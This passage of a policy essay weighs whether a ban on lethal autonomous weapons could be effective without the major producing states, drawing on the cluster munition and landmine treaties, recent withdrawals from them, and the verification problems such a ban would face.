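Singapore raised the main objection at the September meeting. Its delegate said a binding treaty would be the "gold standard" but would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to develop and operate LAWS were not party to it. Most of the countries giving up the weapons would be ones that had few of them.

Supporters of such treaties reply that a ban also changes behaviour in countries that have not joined it. Garcia, whose work on "humanitarian security regimes" Finaud cites in his 2018 paper, writes that these regimes operate "in opposition to the aspirations of the most powerful states". The ban on cluster munitions provides some evidence for this. The United States never joined the convention, but Textron, the last American company making the weapons, stopped in 2016, partly because political opposition had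 made it difficult to get sales approved.

More recent events support Singapore's position. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention banning them in March 2025. Later that year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. A norm can restrain a country's arms purchases for decades and still give way when a hostile neighbour keeps the weapon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, acknowledges that shifting geopolitics and a growing disregard for international law have made humanitarian disarmament harder.

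LAWS may also be harder to stigmatize than mines. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, landmines were killing a person every 20 minutes when the campaign against them began, and everyone could see what had caused the injuries. An autonomous attack can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and the Kargu-2 case in Libya remains unresolved. Members of a treaty would find it difficult to prove compliance unless it required them to record how each attack was carried out, and non-members could easily deny that an attack was autonomous.

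That weakens the case for a treaty among willing states but doesn't defeat it. Finaud expected the nuclear ban to affect allies, transit and investment, and those effects do not depend on detecting a weapon in use. If a LAWS treaty had similar effects, which is again an inference, it could restrict the sale of components and the basing of foreign systems even while the main producers stayed out. Norway and Belgium, two NATO members that want binding rules, would also have to decide whether their forces could join an operation that relied on American autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions convention lets its members fight alongside states that have not joined, on certain conditions, and negotiators on LAWS would probably have to offer something similar.
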